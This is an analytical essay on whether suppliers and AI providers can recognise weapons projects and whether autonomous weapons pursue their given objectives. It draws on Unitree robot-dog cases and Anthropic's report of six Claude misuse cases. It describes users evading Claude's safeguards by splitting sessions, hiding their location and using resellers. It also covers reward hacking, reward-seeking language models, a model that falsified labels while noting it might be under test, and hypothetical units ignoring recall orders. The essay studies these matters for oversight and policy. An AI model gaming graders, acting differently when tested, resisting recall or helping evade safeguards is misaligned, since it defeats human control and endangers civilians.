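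Catch-all controls and usage policies work only if somebody can recognise a weapons project. Sceptics doubt that anyone can do this reliably, since tracking a vehicle and flying to a point are ordinary civilian tasks. Defenders reply that a weapons project eventually involves something out of the ordinary, such as a target list or a command to detonate. The sceptics' case is stronger for hardware, which buyers usually arm after the sale. The evidence is more mixed for software written with a hosted AI model, where the supplier can see much more of the work.

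### Commercial drones and robot dogs

The farm drones that Myanmar's rebels bought from Chinese shops are a typical case of repurposing. A drone that can lift a tank of pesticide can also lift bombs. A shopkeeper might be suspicious of an order for 40 drones, but couldn't tell from an order for one what the buyer planned to do with it. The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* cites the war in Ukraine and Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 as signs of the threat that armed commercial drones pose to regular armies.

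Robot dogs are a better test of suppliers' restrictions because robot makers pledged in October 2022 not to arm them. Robert Playter, the chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) that the company was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals". The best-documented cases since then instead involve armies using robots from Unitree, a Chinese company that signed the pledge.

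On September 9, 2023, US Marines in California fired a training rocket from the back of a four-legged robot. The War Zone identifies the robot as a Unitree Go1, which anyone could buy online from $2,700. An official photo caption in *U.S. Marines test fire the M72 LAW with a Robotic Goat* (Marty, 2023) describes the purpose as testing the robot's "ability to acquire and prosecute targets" with an anti-tank weapon. The officer in charge described a remote trigger, so a Marine behind cover would decide whether to fire.

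Chinese forces have gone further. CNN (2024) reported that in a May 2024 drill with Cambodia, a robot dog carrying an automatic rifle led infantry into a simulated building while a soldier controlled it remotely. Kharon, a research company, identifies the robots in the drill as Unitree's B1 model. In April 2025, the Chinese army released a video of a robot firing a rifle, with the logo of Unitree's Go2 visible in close-up. In July 2025, a vocational college in Chongqing posted footage of a military exercise in which one Unitree robot carried a rifle and another launched a rocket across an athletics field. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of a newer wheeled model appeared in military drills in mid-2026.

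It is hard to tell from this whether Unitree broke its pledge. ThePrint (2024) cites a Financial Times report that the company denied supplying the Chinese army, and how the army got the robots remains unclear. Universities are one possible route. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. Tongji University, which has bid for military contracts, spent $1.15 million on Unitree products in March 2025 and gave research and student training as the reason. That may well be true, but the university could have given the same reason if it weren't.

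In another case, the buyer put its purpose in writing. In December 2022, two months after the pledge, North University of China stated in procurement documents that it was buying Unitree equipment for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may never have seen this statement. But the signatories had promised to review customers' intended uses when possible, and Unitree could reasonably have started by asking a university known for weapons research what it planned to do with the equipment. Outsiders now have little chance of learning what Unitree knows. A RAND researcher told Kharon that under rules China introduced in March 2025, the company could not legally disclose details of the army's use of its robots.

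The technology had already moved between military and civilian hands once. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on designs from research for the US Army. US military funding therefore helped produce a $1,600 consumer robot, and Chinese soldiers then mounted a rifle on one. At any stage, an official could have accurately classified the technology as military or civilian, but that classification could have been out of date a few years later.

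In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may not sign contracts directly with listed companies and does not have to publish its evidence. Listing a whole company avoids judging each sale, but the restriction covers only the Pentagon's own purchases, so it does not stop a Chinese college from mounting a rifle on a robot.

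The robot in CNN's report was armed and remotely controlled, not autonomous. A later owner could add software that selects targets, and the robot would look much the same from outside. The people who supply an autonomous weapon's software, or the AI that writes it, may therefore be best placed to notice a change in the weapon's purpose.

### Six weapons projects on Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report provides unusually direct evidence on whether a weapons objective can be told from a civilian one, because the company could read its users' requests. The report includes six cases in which people used Claude for conventional weapons work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to August 2026.

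| Location | What the users worked on | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and two missile programmes | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| China | A weapon system to intercept torpedoes | Drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Russia | An autonomous swarm of attack drones | Tested software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
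| China | Software for jamming radars and attacking air defences | Built about 16 modules and went through 12 versions |
| Russia | Purchases of dual-use goods for state and defence customers | Automated much of the purchasing work |
| China | Intelligence on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Wrote briefings intended for senior officials |

The Yemeni group ran several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A drone hobbyist might also do some of this work, such as adapting an open-source autopilot. The group concealed its goals and divided the work into sessions that looked less alarming separately. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. Within hours of the failed rocket test, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

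Partway through the project, the user who wrote the air-defence software changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, missile batteries and air bases. This list is close to an objective because it specifies what to attack and where. A company that sells motors or cameras would never see it, but a supplier of hosted AI can see planning that previously almost no one but the planners saw.

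In the torpedo case, the user claimed to be a US defence manufacturer, although Anthropic thinks they worked with a Chinese one. They disguised the project's nationality rather than its military purpose. A supplier that accepted weapons work from approved countries would have had to check the user's claim, and the technical documents alone might not have been enough.

### The Russian drone swarm

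The Russian swarm project is the closest of the six to the example drone. From mid-May 2026, a group that called its project "DronDoc" or "Serafim" used Claude Code to write and test software for small explosive drones that would work together and attack without a human operator.

The drones were to share information and keep coordinating if some failed. An onboard small language model (a smaller version of the AI behind chatbots) would control whether a drone attacked, observed or returned to base. Other software would steer the drone to its target by camera and give the command to detonate. The group also worked on acoustic detection and on locating enemy drone operators from their radio links.

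The group trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine. It sorted objects into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian systems on a list to spare. One of the target classes was "person", so the drones could have selected a human being as a target and detonated without anyone approving the attack. This is the kind of weapon the ICRC most wants to ban.

Anthropic believes the developers were a small freelance team that did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. They appear to have had ties to a regional university. They claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry, a national technology programme and the Advanced Research Foundation, but Anthropic could not verify this. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes the foundation as a state defence research body sometimes compared to DARPA in the United States.

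Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so the developers disguised where they were connecting from. The company linked nine accounts to the group and found that eight did only ordinary freelance work, while all the weapons work it identified came from the ninth. A reviewer who checked one of the nine at random would most likely have seen only freelance work.

Most of the swarm's components could have had an innocent purpose. Rescue teams might want drones that coordinate when one breaks down, and a wildlife researcher might want to detect animals by sound. The "person" class would help in a search for missing hikers. The purpose was clear from the combination of people as targets, a command to detonate, footage of the war, and a repeated strike point in Ukraine's Donetsk region. Much of this evidence is the objective itself, and the rest of the software reveals far less about its purpose.

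With different labels and a different strike point, the same software could serve a Ukrainian unit defending a town. Recognising a weapon is easier than deciding whether someone should be allowed to build it. Anthropic avoids that decision for ordinary customers by prohibiting weapons development altogether in its usage policy, but a government that licenses arms exports to some countries and not others has to make it.

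### A shopping list for Russian customers

In the purchasing case there was no weapon to recognise. The user, who described themselves as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, had five projects under way:

- German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, supposedly for biomedical work
- several thousand solar wafers suitable for use in space
- oxygen systems for aircrew
- a hospital for a unit of Russia's National Guard
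- computer and encryption systems from a state purchasing platform

Claude helped find suppliers and intermediaries, write emails in three languages and compare prices for about 40 items per tender. Anthropic admits such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane on its own. Thousands of purchasing clerks ask for quotes every day, including some who buy magnetometers.

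The user's briefings to their director openly described the arrangements as a way around European trade controls, but the emails to suppliers presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation. A German manufacturer that received one of these emails would have had a plausible story and a delivery address to judge by, while Anthropic also had the internal explanation that contradicted the story. An exporter can meet every reasonable duty to ask about the end use and still know much less than the company whose AI drafted the answer.

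This is a good argument for letting AI companies share such evidence with export authorities, as Anthropic says it did with public bodies in some of its cases. The argument is also uncomfortable, because the same access would let a company read the plans of law-abiding businesses.

### Limits of identity and region checks

Suppliers can avoid some of these judgements by checking who a customer is and where they are. Anthropic banned the user in the torpedo case for violating both its regional rules and its ban on weapons work. The regional breach would have been enough for a ban even if the evidence of weapons work had been weaker.

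But users in both Russian cases got past the regional restrictions. So did several users in the biology section of Anthropic's report, which contains the report's best evidence on what happens after a ban. One operator ran a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service covert access to AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the supporting network. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

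Resellers are a particular weakness because the supplier checks the reseller while someone else uses the product. In the biology case, part of the traffic also went through a service that does not keep users' content. Many honest customers want that privacy, but without a record a supplier can't compare today's harmless-looking request with last month's. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That case had nothing to do with weapons, but a company that struggles to stop thousands of false accounts will also have difficulty stopping a group that uses only nine.

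Stricter identity checks would make new accounts slower and more expensive to get. But a company could confirm that a customer is a freelance programmer from a particular city, and that customer might still be building a drone swarm.

### A million accounts and 20 weapons projects

Even a very accurate detector has trouble finding something rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million accounts use an AI model and 20 of them are working on weapons. The detector catches 90% of the weapons projects and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other accounts.

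The detector finds 18 of the 20 weapons projects. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 innocent accounts, so fewer than one flag in 50 is correct. If the company banned every flagged account, it would lose more than 50 innocent customers for each weapons project it stopped.

The company could have people review the flags before banning any accounts. At half an hour each, 1,018 reviews would take one employee about three months, which is affordable. If the reviewers confirmed 90% of the real projects and mistakenly confirmed 5% of the false alarms, the company would ban about 16 weapons projects and 50 innocent accounts, so about three in four bans would still be wrong.

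Another option is to search only where weapons work is more likely. Suppose 20,000 of the accounts do drone work, and all 20 weapons projects are among them.

| Accounts checked | Innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Projects found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 18 | about 1,000 | 2% |
| 20,000 that do drone work | 0.1% | 18 | about 20 | 47% |
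| 20,000 that do drone work | 2% | 18 | about 400 | 4% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, which makes the problem look solved. A drone racer's questions resemble weapons work far more often than a florist's, so the detector will make more mistakes among people who ask about drones. The narrower search would also miss a purchasing manager who never asks about them.

Detection can still work, but these numbers are a reason to treat a flag as the start of an investigation and to look for several independent signs before banning anyone. A combat-footage dataset, a strike point in a war zone and a command to detonate will rarely occur together by accident. Detection is easier in export licensing because most applicants are already selling sensitive goods, but someone concealing a weapons project may not apply at all.

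### What the six cases say about the rest

Defenders of supplier restrictions can point out that Anthropic found these projects despite the disguises and banned the accounts. Governments and UN investigators have traditionally uncovered such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but an AI company may find one while the weapon is still being designed. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, calls this an "early window into malign activity". Early detection of this kind weakens the claim that nobody can recognise a weapons objective in time to act.

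Anthropic, however, uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the people involved. A ban cuts off access to Claude, but not to other models or to software already built. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. The user who wrote the air-defence software also ran another model on an internal network and had connected it to the software. In the biology case, the operator's platform sent a more permissive competitor the requests that Claude would refuse.

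Nobody can tell from six detected cases how many went undetected. Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate for weapons projects, or the number of innocent users its investigators examined. The detected cases may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic says of biology that users who are open about malicious intent are often unsophisticated, and that more capable users can make their work look beneficial. If weapons developers behave the same way, the team that labelled a target class "person" may have been easier to find than most.

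The company could estimate how many weapons projects it misses by having two teams search the same accounts separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one team finds 12 projects and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's projects. If it has also found half of all projects, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves about four undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to miss a well-hidden project.

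A more direct test would be to hire engineers to run imitation weapons projects without warning the investigators. The engineers could spread the work over several accounts, mix it with ordinary jobs and use designs that would not work. The company could then publish how many of these projects its investigators found, how long each took to find, and how many real customers they wrongly suspected.

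## Does the machine pursue the objective it was given?

Access controls can determine who chooses the vehicle type, square and two-hour period in the drone example, but anyone relying on them assumes that the drone will carry out that objective.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Access controls deal only with who sets the goals. Sceptics doubt that autonomous weapons will reliably achieve those goals, especially as training replaces hand-written rules in more of the software. Others reply that the known failures are ordinary crashes and mistakes, and that armies can contain the damage by limiting where, when and against what they use the weapons.

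Apart from a malfunction, a drone might attack the wrong thing for four reasons. Its crew may have described the target too broadly. Its training may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or taught it a goal that only looked like the right one. Or it may have developed intermediate aims that nobody specified, on its own or as part of a group.

### A description that covers too much

The simplest of these problems involves no fault in the machine. A crew that wants to stop an armoured column might enter "tracked vehicles" as the target, and the drone might then destroy a bulldozer clearing rubble from a road. A better detector wouldn't help, because a bulldozer is a tracked vehicle. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a worse case, in which a drone finds its target in a crowded marketplace and attacks without taking the civilians into account.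 All the scenarios in the white paper are hypothetical.

Access controls can help here because the fault lies in what a person wrote. An experienced officer would probably have thought of the bulldozer, and a second person who had to sign the mission file might have asked about the market. The other problems arise inside the machine, regardless of the rank of the person instructing it.

### When the wrong behaviour scores higher

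Engineers train many machines by reinforcement learning. The system tries many things, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking happens when a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Suppose engineers use a simulator to teach the example drone how to search. A practice flight earns 10 points if the drone's own detector reports an armoured vehicle just before impact, and loses one point for every minute in the air. The drone tries two behaviours. In a careful search, it circles for a second look and goes home if the detector is unsure. In a hasty dive, it heads for the first large vehicle it meets, from a low angle at which the detector often mistakes lorries for armour. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

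| | Careful search | Hasty dive |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in the air | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Detector reports an armoured vehicle | 80% of flights | 60% of flights |
| Drone really hits an armoured vehicle | 80% of flights | 20% of flights |
| Average score | 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 |
| Average score if only real hits earn points | 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 | 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 |

The hasty dive earns twice as many points as the careful search, although it hits the right vehicle only a quarter as often. The engineers can reverse this ranking by having the simulator award the points, because it has a record of what every object is. A real battlefield has no such record, and some things an army should care about, such as whether an attack was worth the harm to bystanders, are hard to score at all.

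In Colijn and Podar's cruder hypothetical example, an army measures enemy presence by the sound of gunfire and tells a machine to reduce it, so the machine attacks construction sites and firework displays. Engineers would probably notice that in the first trial, but they could easily miss the hasty dive because the detector's own reports make it look fairly successful.

How quickly misbehaviour takes over during training depends on how common it is at the start and how much more reward it gets than other behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict this for language models. With one constant fitted to a single training run, the equation predicted the gains in each part of the reward fairly well across 318 runs (a correlation of 0.79). It also predicted how far a change in the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

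Suppose hasty dives make up 5% of the drone's flights at first, and each stage of training doubles their odds relative to careful searches. They would make up 63% of flights after five stages and 98% after ten. If they had started at one flight in a thousand, they would make up only about half after ten stages. Testers who check the drone before this training should therefore look for rare habits that training would strongly reward, as well as common ones.

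### A goal that only looked right in training

A machine can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which a program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run right instead. Running right led to the coin in training, so both goals earned the same reward. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and it can be seen only when the coin is somewhere else. Training levels with the coin in other places would probably have helped, but a better reward wouldn't have.

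Their other example is closer to the drone's detector. Researchers trained an image classifier to find pneumonia in X-rays, and it learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. If every armoured vehicle in the drone's training images had a metal cage on top to protect it from drones, the detector might learn to find cages. It would then pass any test that used similar images, but would mistake a civilian ambulance for an armoured vehicle if the crew had fitted a cage for the same reason.

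Ordinary errors, such as occasionally mistaking a bus for armour in bad light, are scattered, and a second look may correct them. But a detector that has learned to find cages will find them again on the second look, and so will every other drone that carries a copy of it. Colijn and Podar give a hypothetical case of goal misgeneralisation in which a surveillance drone starts to track aid convoys as suspicious enemy movements. This could be either kind of failure, because they don't say whether the drone tracks convoys consistently or has misidentified only a few.

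*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 ways of training software agents on one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features largely determined which goals the agents carried over. If that also holds for weapons, engineers should worry most about conspicuous things that happen to accompany the target, such as the cages.

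### Aims and group behaviour that nobody specified

A machine that plans several steps ahead needs subgoals, intermediate aims that serve its main objective, and its designers may not have thought of them. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, simulated teams played hide-and-seek and earned rewards only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to lock ramps in place before the seekers could use them to climb over walls.

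This was harmless in a game, but Colijn and Podar worry about subgoals such as self-preservation, acquiring resources or removing obstacles. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a conflict calms down, but it keeps fighting because the recall contradicts its order to "defend at all costs". In another, a weapon that learns during a war begins to attack bridges and power plants to weaken the enemy's supply network.

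The example drone is too simple to have this problem, since it only searches for a pattern and dives at it. The Russian swarm project that Anthropic found could more plausibly have it, because a small language model was to decide whether each drone attacked, observed or went home. But the developers gave the model a short list of actions, which leaves less room for surprising plans than an open-ended order would.

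A group of machines can produce unintended results without any clever planning. Suppose a commander sends ten drones and allows three strikes in total. Each drone counts the strikes that the others report by radio and stops hunting when the count reaches three. If the enemy jams the radio, each drone's count stays at zero, and all ten may attack, exceeding the limit by seven strikes even though every drone followed its rule. Chin and colleagues describe a general requirement that the goals of a system's parts fit both the overall goal and one another. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that swarms pose a legal difficulty, because the laws of war treat each attack as the result of a distinct decision, whereas a swarm's decisions are spread over many machines.

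### The drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia

The attack that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far. New York Times reporters inspected debris from two other drones of this kind and photographed the computers inside (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Nvidia confirmed that the photos showed its Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

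The Russian operators chose a particular petrol station but left the drone to pick its exact target there, most likely a propane tank. The drone hit a wall on the way. One of the dead was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student.

The drones had no antennas, which first made Ukrainian officers suspect that they flew without a pilot. The computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read it. They found terrain images that helped the drone stay on course and code that showed which kinds of object it had learned to attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

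The drone was apparently heading where its operators had sent it, and none of this suggests that it had a new goal. A badly steered piloted drone could have killed the same people. A broad target category doesn't explain the deaths either, since there is no sign that the drone mistook the victims for a propane tank. The petrol station, however, was chosen deliberately. Ukrainian officers say that Russia has been aiming its trial drones in the city at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, though its reasons remain unclear.

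Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Nvidia's confirmation supports their account of the hardware but not of the software. The code shows only what the drone could recognise. Investigators would need the drone's last camera images and the detector's output for them to determine what it was steering towards when it hit the wall.

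### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine's own test in 2024 used a far broader objective, which was to attack anything the drones identified as a target in a chosen area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones in this "Terminator mode" cut their radio links near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and searched for targets with onboard AI. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. The account of the test comes from Kokhanovskyy, who described it to New Scientist in June 2026.

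InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that after a test of fully autonomous drones, piloted drones flew over and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. Observers concluded from this that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is plausible, but soldiers on a front line could have died from something else. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and a drone maker has a commercial reason to describe its products as deadly.

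If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drones did what their makers wanted. But the objective was so broad that it is hard to say what would have counted as departing from it. A drone that killed a surrendering soldier would have followed its instructions as closely as one that killed a machine-gunner. It is also unknown how well the drones chose their targets. The test therefore shows the danger of a broad target category, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such machines develop goals of their own.

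### Experiments on reward-seeking

Better evidence about learned goals comes from controlled experiments on language models rather than on weapons. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell a reward-seeking model apart from one that follows the developers' intentions.

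To separate the two, they made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The documents gave the two parties opposing preferences because, in preliminary trials, a model that learned one party's preference tended to assume the others shared it.

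The models came from different stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The figures show how often they broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The pro-completion documents had little effect on the late version, which had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents. But it became honest when it believed that honesty would score well, so its honesty seems to have depended largely on who was scoring it.

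Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please a known party, and on short programming tasks the method identified that party each time.

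In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* presents the work as a step towards safeguards that will hold up in future training. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly predicts that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

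If a machine practices for 10,000 rounds split evenly among ten tasks, a habit that helps with only one task is reinforced in 1,000 rounds. With 1,000 tasks, that habit is reinforced in only ten rounds. The habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 10,000 rounds, however many tasks there are.

The obvious remedy for a program that runs to the right instead of collecting the coin is to vary its training, but this may also encourage a capable model to pursue the score itself.

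These results have little bearing on the example drone, because a detector that only sorts images has no concept of a grader. They are more relevant to a language model that assigns targets or plans attacks. Such a model might do well in an army's acceptance trials because they resemble the graded tasks in its training, and then behave differently in a war.

When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41–51% of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in a test, so Apollo concluded that the low rate was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. An army would have the same difficulty interpreting trial results if its planning software could tell a trial from a battle.

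### Can limits contain the problem?

Limiting the machine itself doesn't require predicting which of these failures will happen. For example, a drone restricted to one square on the map for a set time can hit only what is in that square during that time, even if its detector is flawed.

Suppose the detector wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in 500, and no real target appears. If five civilian vehicles an hour cross the square, the drone sees ten in its two-hour mission, and the chance that it attacks one of them is about 2%. On a busy road with 600 vehicles an hour, the chance is about 91%. Cutting the busy-road mission to ten minutes would reduce it to about 18%. The commander can lower the risk by choosing a quieter location or a shorter mission, without changing the detector or understanding why it fails.

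The calculation assumes that mistakes are random. If the detector has learned to detect cages, a single caged ambulance may be enough to cause a wrong attack, and a shorter mission helps only by reducing the chance that one comes past. Restricting the mission to an area that really is empty of civilians protects them from both random and systematic errors, so limits on the area are probably more useful than a high average score.

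A limit also has to work independently of the part that might fail. A simple timer can disarm the explosive at 16:00 regardless of the detector's output. A boundary is less dependable, because a drone that has lost its position may not detect that it has left the square. A limit on target type is weaker still, because the drone relies on the detector to identify the object. The relevant area also includes the route to the target. The Zaporizhzhia drone exploded before it reached its target, so a rule covering only the petrol station would have left out the people who died.

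A ban on learning after launch prevents a drone from changing its target profile in flight, but it doesn't correct anything the drone learned wrongly before launch. It can also leave the drone's detector out of date. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that target-recognition models need continuous battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. Retraining the detector between missions, as Article 36's proposal allows, would help, but commanders under pressure would want to shorten the tests of each new version.

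Colijn and Podar think that diplomats trust such measures too much. They argue that nobody can measure risks they haven't thought of, that machines may find loopholes in their constraints, and that regulators should therefore deal with the classification algorithm itself. This is a good objection to relying on a list of forbidden behaviours, but it is less convincing against a timer or a small battery, which restrict a machine whether or not anyone foresaw its behaviour. Their scenario of the unit that ignores its recall assumes that someone sent it to fight with no time limit and no separate way to disable it.

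For a long search over a town, where limits offer little protection, the commander would need good evidence about what the machine had actually learned.

### Tests and records that would settle it

Tests for goal misgeneralisation have to separate the intended target from things that usually accompany it. On a closed range, with harmless payloads, testers could show the drone armoured vehicles without cages and lorries with cages. If it ignored the armour and consistently dived at the lorries, it would have learned to target cages instead of armoured vehicles. Testers can't guess every misleading feature in advance, so they would need many combinations of vehicle, background, weather and camouflage, preferably chosen by people who hadn't built the detector.

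Software that plans attacks needs a different test. Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by training one copy of the software on documents in which evaluators reward the number of hits while the commander wants restraint, and another on documents in which evaluators reward restraint while the commander wants more hits. If the two copies planned the same simulated mission very differently, the army would have reason to distrust good results from its ordinary trials. For a swarm, testers could cut the radio links partway through an exercise and count the strikes.

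Records from real attacks are harder to get, because a drone that flies without a link sends nothing back. An army could have each drone store the signed mission file, the version of its model, its route, any later instructions, and the camera images and detector scores from its final approach. It would want to encrypt these so that an enemy who recovered the wreck could not read them. The Ukrainian investigators could learn what they did only because the Russian computer was unencrypted. Outside inquiries would therefore depend on the army handing over the key, or on an international body with the power to demand it. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) calls for an agreement that includes the authority to investigate incidents.

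Public databases would also need to record more carefully who decided what. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to Kramer, people had selected the station and the drone crashed before reaching its target. OECD's entry on the Bakhmut test, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), calls the deaths "confirmed", although the claim rests on a drone maker's account. Anyone who counted such entries as evidence of machines choosing their own goals would reach the wrong conclusion.

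With better records, investigators could compare each strike with the mission file. If a wrongly struck object fits the written description, the description was too broad. If the wrong strikes have little in common, ordinary error is the most likely cause. If many drones with the same model repeatedly and accurately hit the same kind of wrong object, they have probably learned a different goal, and engineers could then check whether the training score had rewarded that goal. The army would also have to keep records of uneventful flights, so that investigators could tell whether ten wrong strikes came from 50 flights or 50,000.
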